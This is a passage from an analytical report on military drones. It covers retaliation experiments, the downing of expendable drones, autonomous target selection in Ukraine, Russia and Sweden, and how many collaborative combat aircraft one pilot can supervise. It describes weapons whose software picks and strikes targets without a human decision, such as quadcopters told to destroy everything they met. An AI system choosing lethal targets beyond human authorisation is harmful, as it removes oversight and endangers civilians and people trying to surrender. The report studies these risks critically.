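A drone's ability to wait and watch before attacking depends on endurance and good sensors, which cost money. The Reaper can fly for more than 24 hours, according to Task & Purpose, but it is one of the most expensive drones in use. The cheapest version of the Valkyrie, which a commander would least mind losing, also has the least sensor equipment. A one-way drone is lost whether or not it finds the right target, so its operator has a reason to use it on something before the fuel runs out.

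A low price therefore lets commanders wait longer before attacking, but they will probably use the extra time only if they are ordered to. In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener asks how democracies should design institutions that prevent unnecessary harm before it occurs. Such institutions seem a sounder basis for restraint than hoping that drones stay expensive.

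### Experiments on risk and retaliation

Researchers have tested whether people take more risks with drones and whether they retaliate less after losing one. Most of this work compares crewed with uncrewed aircraft, not cheap drones with expensive ones, so it is only indirect evidence about the three classes.

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports a survey experiment that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran in 2016. The respondents were 259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public and 656 people whom CNAS recruited as experts, almost half of whom had served in the military. Everyone read about a territorial dispute, but a randomly chosen half read a version with drones and the other half read a version with crewed aircraft.

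One survey question was whether to send aircraft into the disputed area if they had a 50 percent chance of being shot down. All three groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The size of the gap among the American public is uncertain because two accounts of the survey differ. The CNAS text reports support of almost 52 percent for drones and about 10 points less for crewed aircraft, while AFCEA's news report, *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, gives almost 70 percent for drones and 38 percent for crewed aircraft.

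In another question, respondents imagined that the other country had shot down one of their own country's aircraft, and said whether they would approve of shooting down the next military plane it sent, crewed or not. Among the American public, 23 percent approved after the loss of a drone and 64 percent after the loss of a crewed aircraft. The experts answered similarly. In the Indian sample the difference was not statistically significant, and support for escalating over a drone was considerably higher than among the American public. Respondents with military service were more willing to escalate over a drone, which matters because officers draw up the options that political leaders choose from.

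Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied the decision in more depth. Twenty-eight people with military experience played a wargame in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four crew members had died.

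In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, none of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, all three strike recommendations would come from the crewed-aircraft teams by chance only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg rightly puts more weight on the players' discussions, since seven games are too few for statistical inference. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

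In a follow-up survey, 158 US military officers chose among five responses to the loss of an aircraft, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

The wargames do not isolate the effect of price, because the Predator was uncrewed and cost just over $4 million, while the MC-12 had a crew and cost $17 million. The discussions suggest that the crew mattered far more than the price, because teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the deaths but did not mention the money. But one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or carrying out a strike. These remarks are slight evidence that losing an exquisite drone might provoke a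 stronger reaction than losing a cheap one. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, and sooner for countries with small fleets. An experiment on the three classes would use only uncrewed aircraft and vary their price, the secrets they carry and the number left in the fleet.

Not retaliating for a lost drone can also encourage rivals to shoot down more. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drone when they thought retaliation was unlikely. Consistent with this, 72 percent of the American public in the CNAS survey said they would shoot down an intruding drone, compared with 45 percent for a crewed aircraft.

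Later evidence weakens the claim that drones make force more popular. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, by Walsh and Schulzke, set out the case that fewer military casualties should make drone strikes more popular than operations with ground troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) repeated and extended their design in three survey experiments, but told respondents that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or troops. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed. People in the earlier studies may have assumed that leaders choose drones for particular kinds of conflict, and reacted to the conflict they imagined.

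*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) argues that leaders use drones in a wider range of situations, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate. Drones may also supply intelligence that helps to avert a conflict. This is a mixed result for an overseer, because more frequent but smaller uses of force could avoid wars and still involve more unintended engagements.

### The Global Hawk and after

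In the best-known real case, an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk on 20 June 2019. Lin-Greenberg prices the large surveillance drone at $130 million. Iran said the drone had violated its airspace. CENTCOM, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, said it was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz (*U.S. Central Command Statement*, 2019).

President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said a general had estimated that the strikes would kill 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Trump had already said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". A United States Institute of Peace (USIP) chronology also records an Iranian commander's claim that Iran had spared a nearby American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board. The United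 States imposed further sanctions and, according to Lin-Greenberg, responded with a cyberattack.

The case fits the wargames well and counts against the idea that a high price alone drives retaliation. But it is a weak test, because Trump may have had other reasons for restraint. He had campaigned on getting out of long wars, and he doubted that Iran's leaders had authorised the shootdown. He also came close to retaliating, by his own account calling off the strike ten minutes beforehand.

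In May 2026 the United States responded more violently to the loss of a much cheaper drone. After Iran shot down an MQ-1, American aircraft struck Iranian radar sites and drone command posts, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026). Iran then said it had targeted American soldiers in Kuwait, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites, then downs missiles Tehran fired at troops* (2026). The drone's low price did not keep the incident small, but its loss was probably not the main cause of the strikes, since the two countries had been at war since February and CENTCOM cited the shootdown as only one of several Iranian actions.

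## Expendable drones and target selection without a radio link

Armies have two reasons to make one-way attack drones more autonomous. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and armies can buy cheap drones faster than they can train people to fly them. Jamming is mostly a reason to automate the end of the flight. The shortage of pilots gives armies a stronger reason than jamming does to let software choose the target.

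### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

A pilot steering a drone into a target relies on two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and one carrying commands to it. An enemy can jam either signal with radio noise. The link tends to be weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers and low enough for buildings and hills to block the signal. If the link fails then, the drone will probably miss.

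Drones can attack without a radio link even if software doesn't choose the target. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, although the cable limits the range and can snag. With last-stage guidance, a person picks the target while the radio link still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. This requires the person to see the target before the link fails.

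Last-stage guidance does less to solve the shortage of pilots. Unlike a drone that finds its own target, it still takes up a person for every attack, though it makes the pilot's job easier. An executive at MARSS, which sells software for commanding drones, told Janes that Ukraine still needs about one pilot per drone and doesn't have enough pilots. The company benefits from saying so, but the claim fits the CSIS account of three to six people working to hit one target with one drone.

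A low price encourages targeting autonomy mainly because it lets a country buy more drones than it can crew. A country can find crews for 20 expensive drones, but probably not for 200,000 cheap ones.

### Four ways to reach a target

The arrangements below differ in when a person last makes a decision that affects the attack. The final column shows how old that decision can be at impact. The speeds and distances in the second and third rows are examples.

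| Arrangement | Last human decision | Can anyone call off the attack? | Age of the decision at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human steers to impact | The pilot's final steering command | Yes, while the link works | About a second |
| A human picks the target and software follows it | Confirming the object to follow | Only if the link survives and the software accepts a cancellation | 18 seconds, from 500 metres at 100 km/h |
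| The drone flies to preset coordinates | Launching the drone at a chosen place | Not without a long-range link | Over five hours, for 1,000 km at 180 km/h |
| The drone searches an area for a type of target | Launching it with a set area and list of target types | Only if someone is watching over a working link | Up to nine hours of searching, for the Harpy |

When a drone uses last-stage guidance, the operator should usually treat the choice of target as final, because crews use the software where they expect to lose the radio link. If the software then switches from an army lorry to the bus next to it, it may be impossible to correct the mistake.

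The difference between following a target and searching for one can also be small. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that the software on their Bumblebee drones picks out a particular target from a database of targets, locks on and guides the drone to impact, with or without a pilot. A human selects the target if a pilot confirms the object, but the software selects it if the drone locks on by itself.

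### LUCAS and flights to preset coordinates

The US military's Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a one-way drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. It costs about $35,000, so it is expendable by any of the definitions above. In December 2025, CENTCOM announced a unit equipped with it. At the start of the war with Iran in February 2026, the command said the unit was using one-way attack drones in combat for the first time.

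A basic expendable drone works much like a slow, cheap cruise missile. Planners choose a place, enter its coordinates and launch. CENTCOM describes LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, but that is true of any drone that flies a programmed route. If planners chose a particular radar station and the drone flew to it, people selected the target. The announcement that LUCAS had been used in combat does not establish that every drone flew to a preset target. Some airframes in official photographs appear to carry cameras and satellite antennas, which could let an operator redirect a drone or call off an attack.

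Coordinates identify a place, not what is there when the drone arrives. That matters little for a bridge but a lot for a parked convoy, which may have left hours earlier. The drone may also miss the place, because jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the pilot's link. Better navigation helps prevent such misses without letting the drone select its target.

Manufacturers can add a camera and recognition software to the same airframe. Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian version of the Shahed and found an Nvidia computer on board, according to UNITED24 Media. The agency believes the computer lets the drone recognise targets and guide itself at the end of its flight. A drone with that equipment could fly to a set of coordinates and then look for something to hit, which would move it from the third arrangement to the fourth.

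### How common each arrangement is

There is no good public count of how many strikes are made by drones that a pilot steers and how many by drones that finish the attack by themselves. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but this figure combines the two.

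The best evidence suggests that people still choose most targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI usually takes over particular functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, and that systems typically don't find, select and engage targets on their own. That account is somewhat dated for a fast-moving field. But in September 2026 Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such drones had not yet arrived, though she considered it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within a few years.

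Last-stage guidance is spreading quickly. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems that rely on AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The ministry also says that a human still makes the decision to strike, but this is a statement of policy and doesn't show what every unit does.

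Drones that search for targets without a human choosing them appear to be rare, but they have been used outside the laboratory. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed one case. About two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. This was a one-off test, and the account comes from the company that made the drones. If the account is accurate, the instructions were even broader than the Harpy's, because they did not limit the drones to a type of target.

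Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but the drones that struck Kyiv may not have done all of this, since "autonomous guidance" may refer only to navigation.

### What guidance software does to hit rates

Kateryna Bondar estimated for CSIS in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the higher rates, an army would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten, and correspondingly less of its pilots' time. These figures are an estimate, not a published record of combat strikes. Units may also save their better drones for targets that are easier to hit, which would exaggerate the software's effect.

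Ukraine's defence ministry has released one combat statistic, a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since the beginning of the year. The ministry gave neither the starting number nor the number of failures. If units flew ten times as many of these drones, successes would rise tenfold without any improvement in accuracy.

The ministry's range test is more informative. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice, and six of the seven did.

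If p is the chance of a hit on each attempt, the chance of passing is p²(3 − 2p). If all seven systems were equally good, six passes would fit best with a hit rate of about 76 percent, close to Bondar's estimate. The sample is small, though. Even if every system hit only half the time, there would be about a 6 percent chance that at least six would pass.

The published description also mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. A strike on any vehicle the software had locked on to would count as a hit, even if that vehicle were a school bus. The test therefore shows that the software can steer a drone into a vehicle, but provides much less evidence about whether it would hit the right one.

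### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the case in The New York Times, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

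People had still made the most important choice, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. According to The Insider, operators directed the drone to that station, and its software then selected a target there by itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. On this account, the drone had targeting autonomy only within a very small area, so "fully autonomous" is too strong a description. The drone never reached its target because it failed to get around a building, and that failure was the immediate cause of the deaths.

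The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Bondar told The New York Times the Nvidia chips were the best evidence yet that Russia was experimenting with AI. That seems a fair reading, but neither a chip nor any software recovered from it proves what the drone did in its last few seconds.

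### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, and detected several objects. Its software, rather than a person, chose which one to attack. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it.

Press reports in September disagreed about how much people had contributed. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, described a drone that needed no human input or outside communications. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, pointed out that it had relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) gives a fuller account that mostly reconciles the two. People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed a button to start it. The people running the test kept a link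 open for the whole flight, though the software didn't need it, and a pilot stood by but never intervened.

The launch was therefore the last human decision that shaped the attack, although the pilot could still have called it off. Because of that ability, the drone would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. In combat, jamming could stop the pilot from intervening, and the drone would still choose its target in the same way.

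The boundary that people drew on the map probably did more for safety than anything else in the test. On a closed range, the organisers can know every object inside the boundary, so even the software's worst choice would destroy only a vehicle they had agreed to put at risk. The same boundary around a village would offer far less protection. The control a boundary provides depends on how well people know what is inside it and whether that changes before the drone finishes its attack.

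People also influenced the choice of target by deciding what counted as valuable. Scaleout, the company behind the software, explains in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) that users can set the criteria for ranking targets before each mission. The drone updates the ranking as it flies and can switch to a higher-ranked target without human approval. An officer who approved the criteria would know how targets were ranked but would not know which one the drone would attack.

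Scaleout's article probably describes the same test, although some details differ. It names a different drone and lists the target types as launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, not engineering vehicles. Perhaps the engineering vehicle stood in for one of these. The article also sets the mission "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is roughly 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. More importantly, Scaleout reports how accurately the drone located its targets but not how many times it flew or how often it chose the wrong target. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems Bofors, which hosted the demonstration, did not mention the strike in its press release.

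NATO's innovation accelerator selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project on aerial reconnaissance, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). The term "NATO-backed" doesn't mean that NATO commissioned or endorsed an autonomous strike.

In a British test in Wales, the drones picked the targets, but a human had to approve the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). Eight quadcopters took off by themselves, and two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets. Scaleout says its software can run at different levels of autonomy depending on the mission and the rules of engagement, so the Swedish drone could presumably have waited for approval too, but the people who designed its test chose not to require that.

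The Swedish drone dropped its explosive instead of crashing into the vehicle, so it may have been reusable. The same software could also guide a one-way drone.

### What the UN report on the Kargu-2 established

The disputed 2021 report on the Kargu-2 came from the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya. It concerned fighting in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The passage on the Kargu-2 is short, and its wording supports much less than the common claim that this was the first time an autonomous weapon hunted down people.

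The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. Because of the "or", the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out every attack. The panel also called the autonomous weapons' ability to attack without a data link "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", but this describes only what they could do. The passage doesn't identify anyone a Kargu-2 killed or any target it selected.

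STM's denial is not conclusive either. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. That would be true if the operator pressed it after choosing a particular target, but also if the operator pressed it at launch and the software then found and chose the target. STM also had a commercial reason to promote the drone's autonomous abilities, which it advertised before the controversy, and a reputational reason to play them down afterwards.

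It is reasonable to conclude that a weapon that may have been able to select targets was present in Libya, but nobody has publicly shown that it did so. Recordings from the control station or the drone's own logs might show whether it did, but a one-way drone's logs are usually destroyed with it. The Bakhmut test is better evidence that autonomous drones have killed soldiers, because the manufacturer says that they did, though nobody else has confirmed it.

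### The military and humanitarian cases

The military case begins with operator safety. Pilots of small drones often work within a few kilometres of the front, and an enemy who traces their radio signals can attack them. A drone that needs no link lets them work from farther away or leave as soon as they have launched it, and it can get through jamming that would defeat a remotely piloted drone. For a country fighting off an invasion, these advantages may decide whether it holds its ground. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the dilemma as a balance between ethics and survival.

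Critics can reply that last-stage guidance already provides much of this. If a person picks the target when the drone is 500 metres away and software guides it from there, the strike can survive jamming without the machine choosing the target. The pilot may still have to transmit until then, but fibre-optic cables reduce the danger this creates.

This reply is good, but it weakens as jamming improves. If the link fails five kilometres from the target instead of 500 metres, the operator has to choose from a distance at which a lorry may be a few pixels wide or not visible at all. The army then has to give up the attack, find another way to see the target or let the drone choose. Jamming can therefore push armies towards targeting autonomy, though much less directly than people often assume.

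The humanitarian case rests largely on the last column of the table. The earlier a human makes the final decision, the more can change before impact. Civilians may return to a house, or an ambulance may pull up beside a tank. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and sparing non-combatants.

People who surrender are an especially hard case. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut, Ruslan Anitin, gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators understood and used the drone to lead him to Ukrainian lines. A drone programmed to destroy everything it encountered would have attacked him anyway. Wounded soldiers raise the same problem, since someone too badly hurt to fight may look much the same on camera as someone lying in wait.

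Defenders of autonomy can answer that human pilots don't reliably show mercy either. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on video. Defenders can also argue that an autonomous drone should be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise use, which may be less accurate. Artillery crews, for example, usually can't see the people they hit and can't call back a shell after firing it.

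That is a strong argument against treating a pilot as a guarantee of restraint, but a weaker one for removing the pilot, because a video link at least makes mercy possible. The link also helps investigators establish who was responsible. The chain of responsibility becomes harder to reconstruct once AI selects and attacks targets by itself (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Commanders can make it less dangerous for a drone to select its own targets by limiting its search to radars or armoured vehicles, in a small area with no civilians and for a short time. Even then, a radar's crew could surrender. Limits on where and how long the drone searches help much less when the target is a person. An enemy soldier who is fighting and one who is surrendering may wear the same uniform and stand in the same trench, so the software would have to tell them apart by what they are trying to do.

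## Attritable drones supervised by a pilot or a single operator

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) need software because the pilot supervising them is already flying a fighter, whereas armies put software on one-way drones partly because they have too few pilots. The US Air Force therefore wants the pilot to assign tasks, software to plan the tasks and fly the drones, and a person to authorise each use of a weapon. Test flights have shown that a pilot can give a CCA orders from the cockpit, but it is less certain that the pilot can also make a careful decision to fire while flying.

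### From an order to a flight path

The Air Force's first two CCAs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Officials describe them as aircraft they can afford to lose, although each is estimated to cost more than $20 million.

A fighter pilot who wants a CCA to scout ahead sends it a short order, and software on the drone works out the route, speed and manoeuvres. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*, written before the Air Force had chosen who would build the CCAs, explains that the pilot of a single-seat fighter can't micromanage a drone during aerial combat, let alone several, so the drone has to turn fairly simple commands into complex missions.

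In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). A year later, an F-22 pilot did the same with a YFQ-44A, issuing "high-level tactical directives" that the drone's software carried out with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs, and the Air Force is also considering the F-16, F-35A and F-15E. Both demonstrations involved one pilot and one drone, the easiest ratio to supervise.

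The person in charge may also be on the ground. Military Times (2026) reported in February that a YFQ-42A had followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours on its first flight with Collins Aerospace mission software. The YFQ-44A uses mission software from Shield AI, whose Hivemind program let CCAs fly in formation for the first time in November. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft also practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

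Pilots can supervise a drone properly only if they have some idea of what it will do next. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots will not trust autonomous wingmen unless they understand exactly how the aircraft will behave, and that in some cases "less autonomy is the better solution". Steve Fendley of Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie, told Inside Unmanned Systems that no human can accurately determine what a true swarm will do, so Kratos has kept to software that behaves predictably. But predictable software may cope badly with a situation its programmers never considered.

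### Weapons tests and the promise of a human decision

By the end of November 2026, the Air Force had ordered both CCAs into production and planned to buy at least 500 of this first generation by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Four of the aircraft are now in the programme's largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

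The YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A have both fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A began flight testing in October 2025 and fired its missile in July 2026 (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). The YFQ-42A followed in November (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026), launching its missile from an internal bay that helps hide the weapon from enemy radar. Each fired at a "digital target" rather than a real aircraft. The tests showed that a CCA can launch a missile on a person's command, but not whether the person or the software would recognise a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

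After the July shot, the U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It added that only a human operator, who has command and control of the aircraft at all times, can decide to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical weapons programmes, said that CCAs could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

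These statements are consistent if the pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and the software then flies the drone into position and fires at the right moment. The drone would then be a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The statements are much harder to reconcile if the pilot's "parameters" are an area of sky, a type of aircraft and a ten-minute period, because the pilot has then authorised an attack but the software selects the target. White did not specify the parameters.

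Anduril's account of the July test is closer to the first reading. Mark Shushnar, its vice president for autonomous airpower, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's Lattice software took in a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft. A track is a moving symbol that software builds from sensor reports. The operator chose the symbol, but at long range would usually have to rely on sensors and software to identify the object it represented.

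The promise may also have a time limit. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*, officials emphasised that humans would keep the authority to release weapons through developmental testing. The July promise had no such limit, and the Air Force called human oversight a foundational principle of the programme. But US policy doesn't require a human decision at every strike, so the service could presumably drop the promise without breaking the directive, as long as the changed weapon passed any reviews it requires.

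### The span-of-control formula

Cheap aircraft are useful partly because a military can buy several for each pilot, so it matters how many one person can supervise. A standard estimate comes from robotics. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on controlling military swarms, credits it to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

N = NT/IT + 1

N is the number of vehicles one operator can handle. NT, the neglect time, is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 15 seconds, N is 60/15 + 1, or 5. While the first drone flies unattended for a minute, the operator has just enough time to attend to four others.

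Each drone takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20 percent of the operator's time, so five drones take up all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites research in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60 percent of the time, and four would raise that to 80 percent, above the threshold. If we assume that flying a fighter already takes half of a pilot's time, the 70 percent threshold leaves room for one drone. Early plans described by Inside Unmanned Systems assigned two CCAs to each fighter and suggested that one future fighter could in theory control up to five.

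Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a drone spends waiting for the operator:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone that needs help has to wait if the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed the problem. In the earlier example, a 15-second wait reduces N from 5 to 3, because 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. The table uses hypothetical times to show how quickly N falls as conditions get harder.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Vehicles per person |
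|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine flight | 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Routine flight with a wait | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Each interaction is a careful weapons decision | 60 s | 45 s | 0 s | 2.3 |
| A fight in which drones often need help | 20 s | 30 s | 15 s | 1.4 |

Cummings and Mitchell stress that the formula gives an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a given person will manage. It still shows a conflict between supervising more drones and supervising them carefully. An air force can raise this limit by shortening each interaction, but if the interaction is a decision to fire, the operator has less time to spot a mistake.

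### Why combat is harder than the formula assumes

The formula works best when the vehicles are alike, do separate jobs and need help at different times. None of these conditions holds in combat, and timing is probably the worst problem. Drones that meet the same enemy formation are likely to need decisions at the same time. If four requests arrive at once and each takes 15 seconds, the last drone waits 45 seconds. In that time, two jets flying towards each other at 900 km/h each get 22.5 kilometres closer. The pilot could therefore be overwhelmed during an engagement even if the average number of requests per minute is manageable.

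Drones also need more of the operator's attention when they cooperate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* gives the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them because moving one changes what the other must do. Similarly, a CCA that turns away to avoid a missile may stop tracking the aircraft that another CCA is about to attack.

An enemy can shorten the neglect time by jamming the drones, sending decoys or attacking. These actions also make the pilot's own fighter harder to fly. A ground operator has no fighter to fly and usually isn't under fire, but sees the fight only through a data link.

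Operators can reduce their workload by giving one order to a whole group of drones instead of a separate order to each. This helps with orders such as "patrol this area" or "go home". It helps little with weapons, because four proposed targets need four separate judgments, and a pilot who approves them all with one tap saves time by not checking them.

### Experiments on supervising several vehicles

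Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones took off with their routes and targets already planned, and the operator watched their progress and changed the plan when something unexpected happened. In some cases the operator also had to arm and fire the weapons. Adding the waiting times to the formula reduced the estimated number of drones per person by up to 67 percent.

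Drones waited mostly because operators had lost track of events and didn't realise that they had to step in. More automation only partly solved this. Even when the operator mainly handled exceptions, waiting cut the estimate by 36 percent. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose awareness when they are bored as well as when they are overworked. Their percentages are estimates from a model and an experiment with four drones per person, so they don't show how many CCAs a trained pilot could handle. But newer software doesn't remove the problem of inattention.

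Software that plans for itself frees up some of a person's time. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task while answering puzzle questions. The measured limit was 2.30 robots per person when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it couldn't, which means each robot took about 43 percent and 60 percent of a person's attention, respectively.

In newer work, the number of drones per person is higher for calm, repetitive jobs. In three preliminary trials of *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones, people took about 51 seconds to replan a drone's path, about 38 to take manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS, and about 5 to approve a take-off after charging. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. These times imply that one person can supervise roughly 9 to 12 drones. But nobody was trying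 to destroy the drones, and a late response did little more than make the inspection less efficient. The replanning time is also a warning for CCAs, because if changing an inspection route takes 51 seconds, 15 seconds looks short for deciding whether to kill someone.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for a remote operator to help automated road vehicles that had stopped at road works. Judging from its statistics, the study had 23 participants. The more requests there were, the longer each waited for an answer on average. The wait was always shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory. This supports the Air Force's choice to have pilots assign tasks and leave the steering to software, although a jet in combat can't wait safely for help as a stopped car can.

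The most important measure for human control is how often a busy supervisor approves the wrong target, and none of these experiments recorded it. A pilot who always pressed yes could answer every request on time and score very well by the formula.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with a task that resembles a CCA pilot's decision. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and with some or all of the identifying features obscured.

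After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The advice varied at random in whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training. A control group received no advice.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, those with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching. The estimate was 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

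The switching rate does not measure automation bias, though. Some of the advice was correct, so following it was often the right decision, and anyone whose first answer agreed with the advice had no reason to switch. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, where guessing would average 2.5, so they may have been wise to take advice. Trained pilots should do better on their own, and the study found that people who had scored well during practice were less likely to switch.

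The finding most relevant to CCAs is that people were more likely to switch their answers after AI advice when the pictures were harder, by about 3.5 percentage points. Describing the AI as well tested added less than 2 points. A pilot will therefore tend to rely on the software most when the target is hardest to identify. This is sensible if the software identifies targets better than the pilot in those conditions, but dangerous if the same clutter or jamming impairs both.

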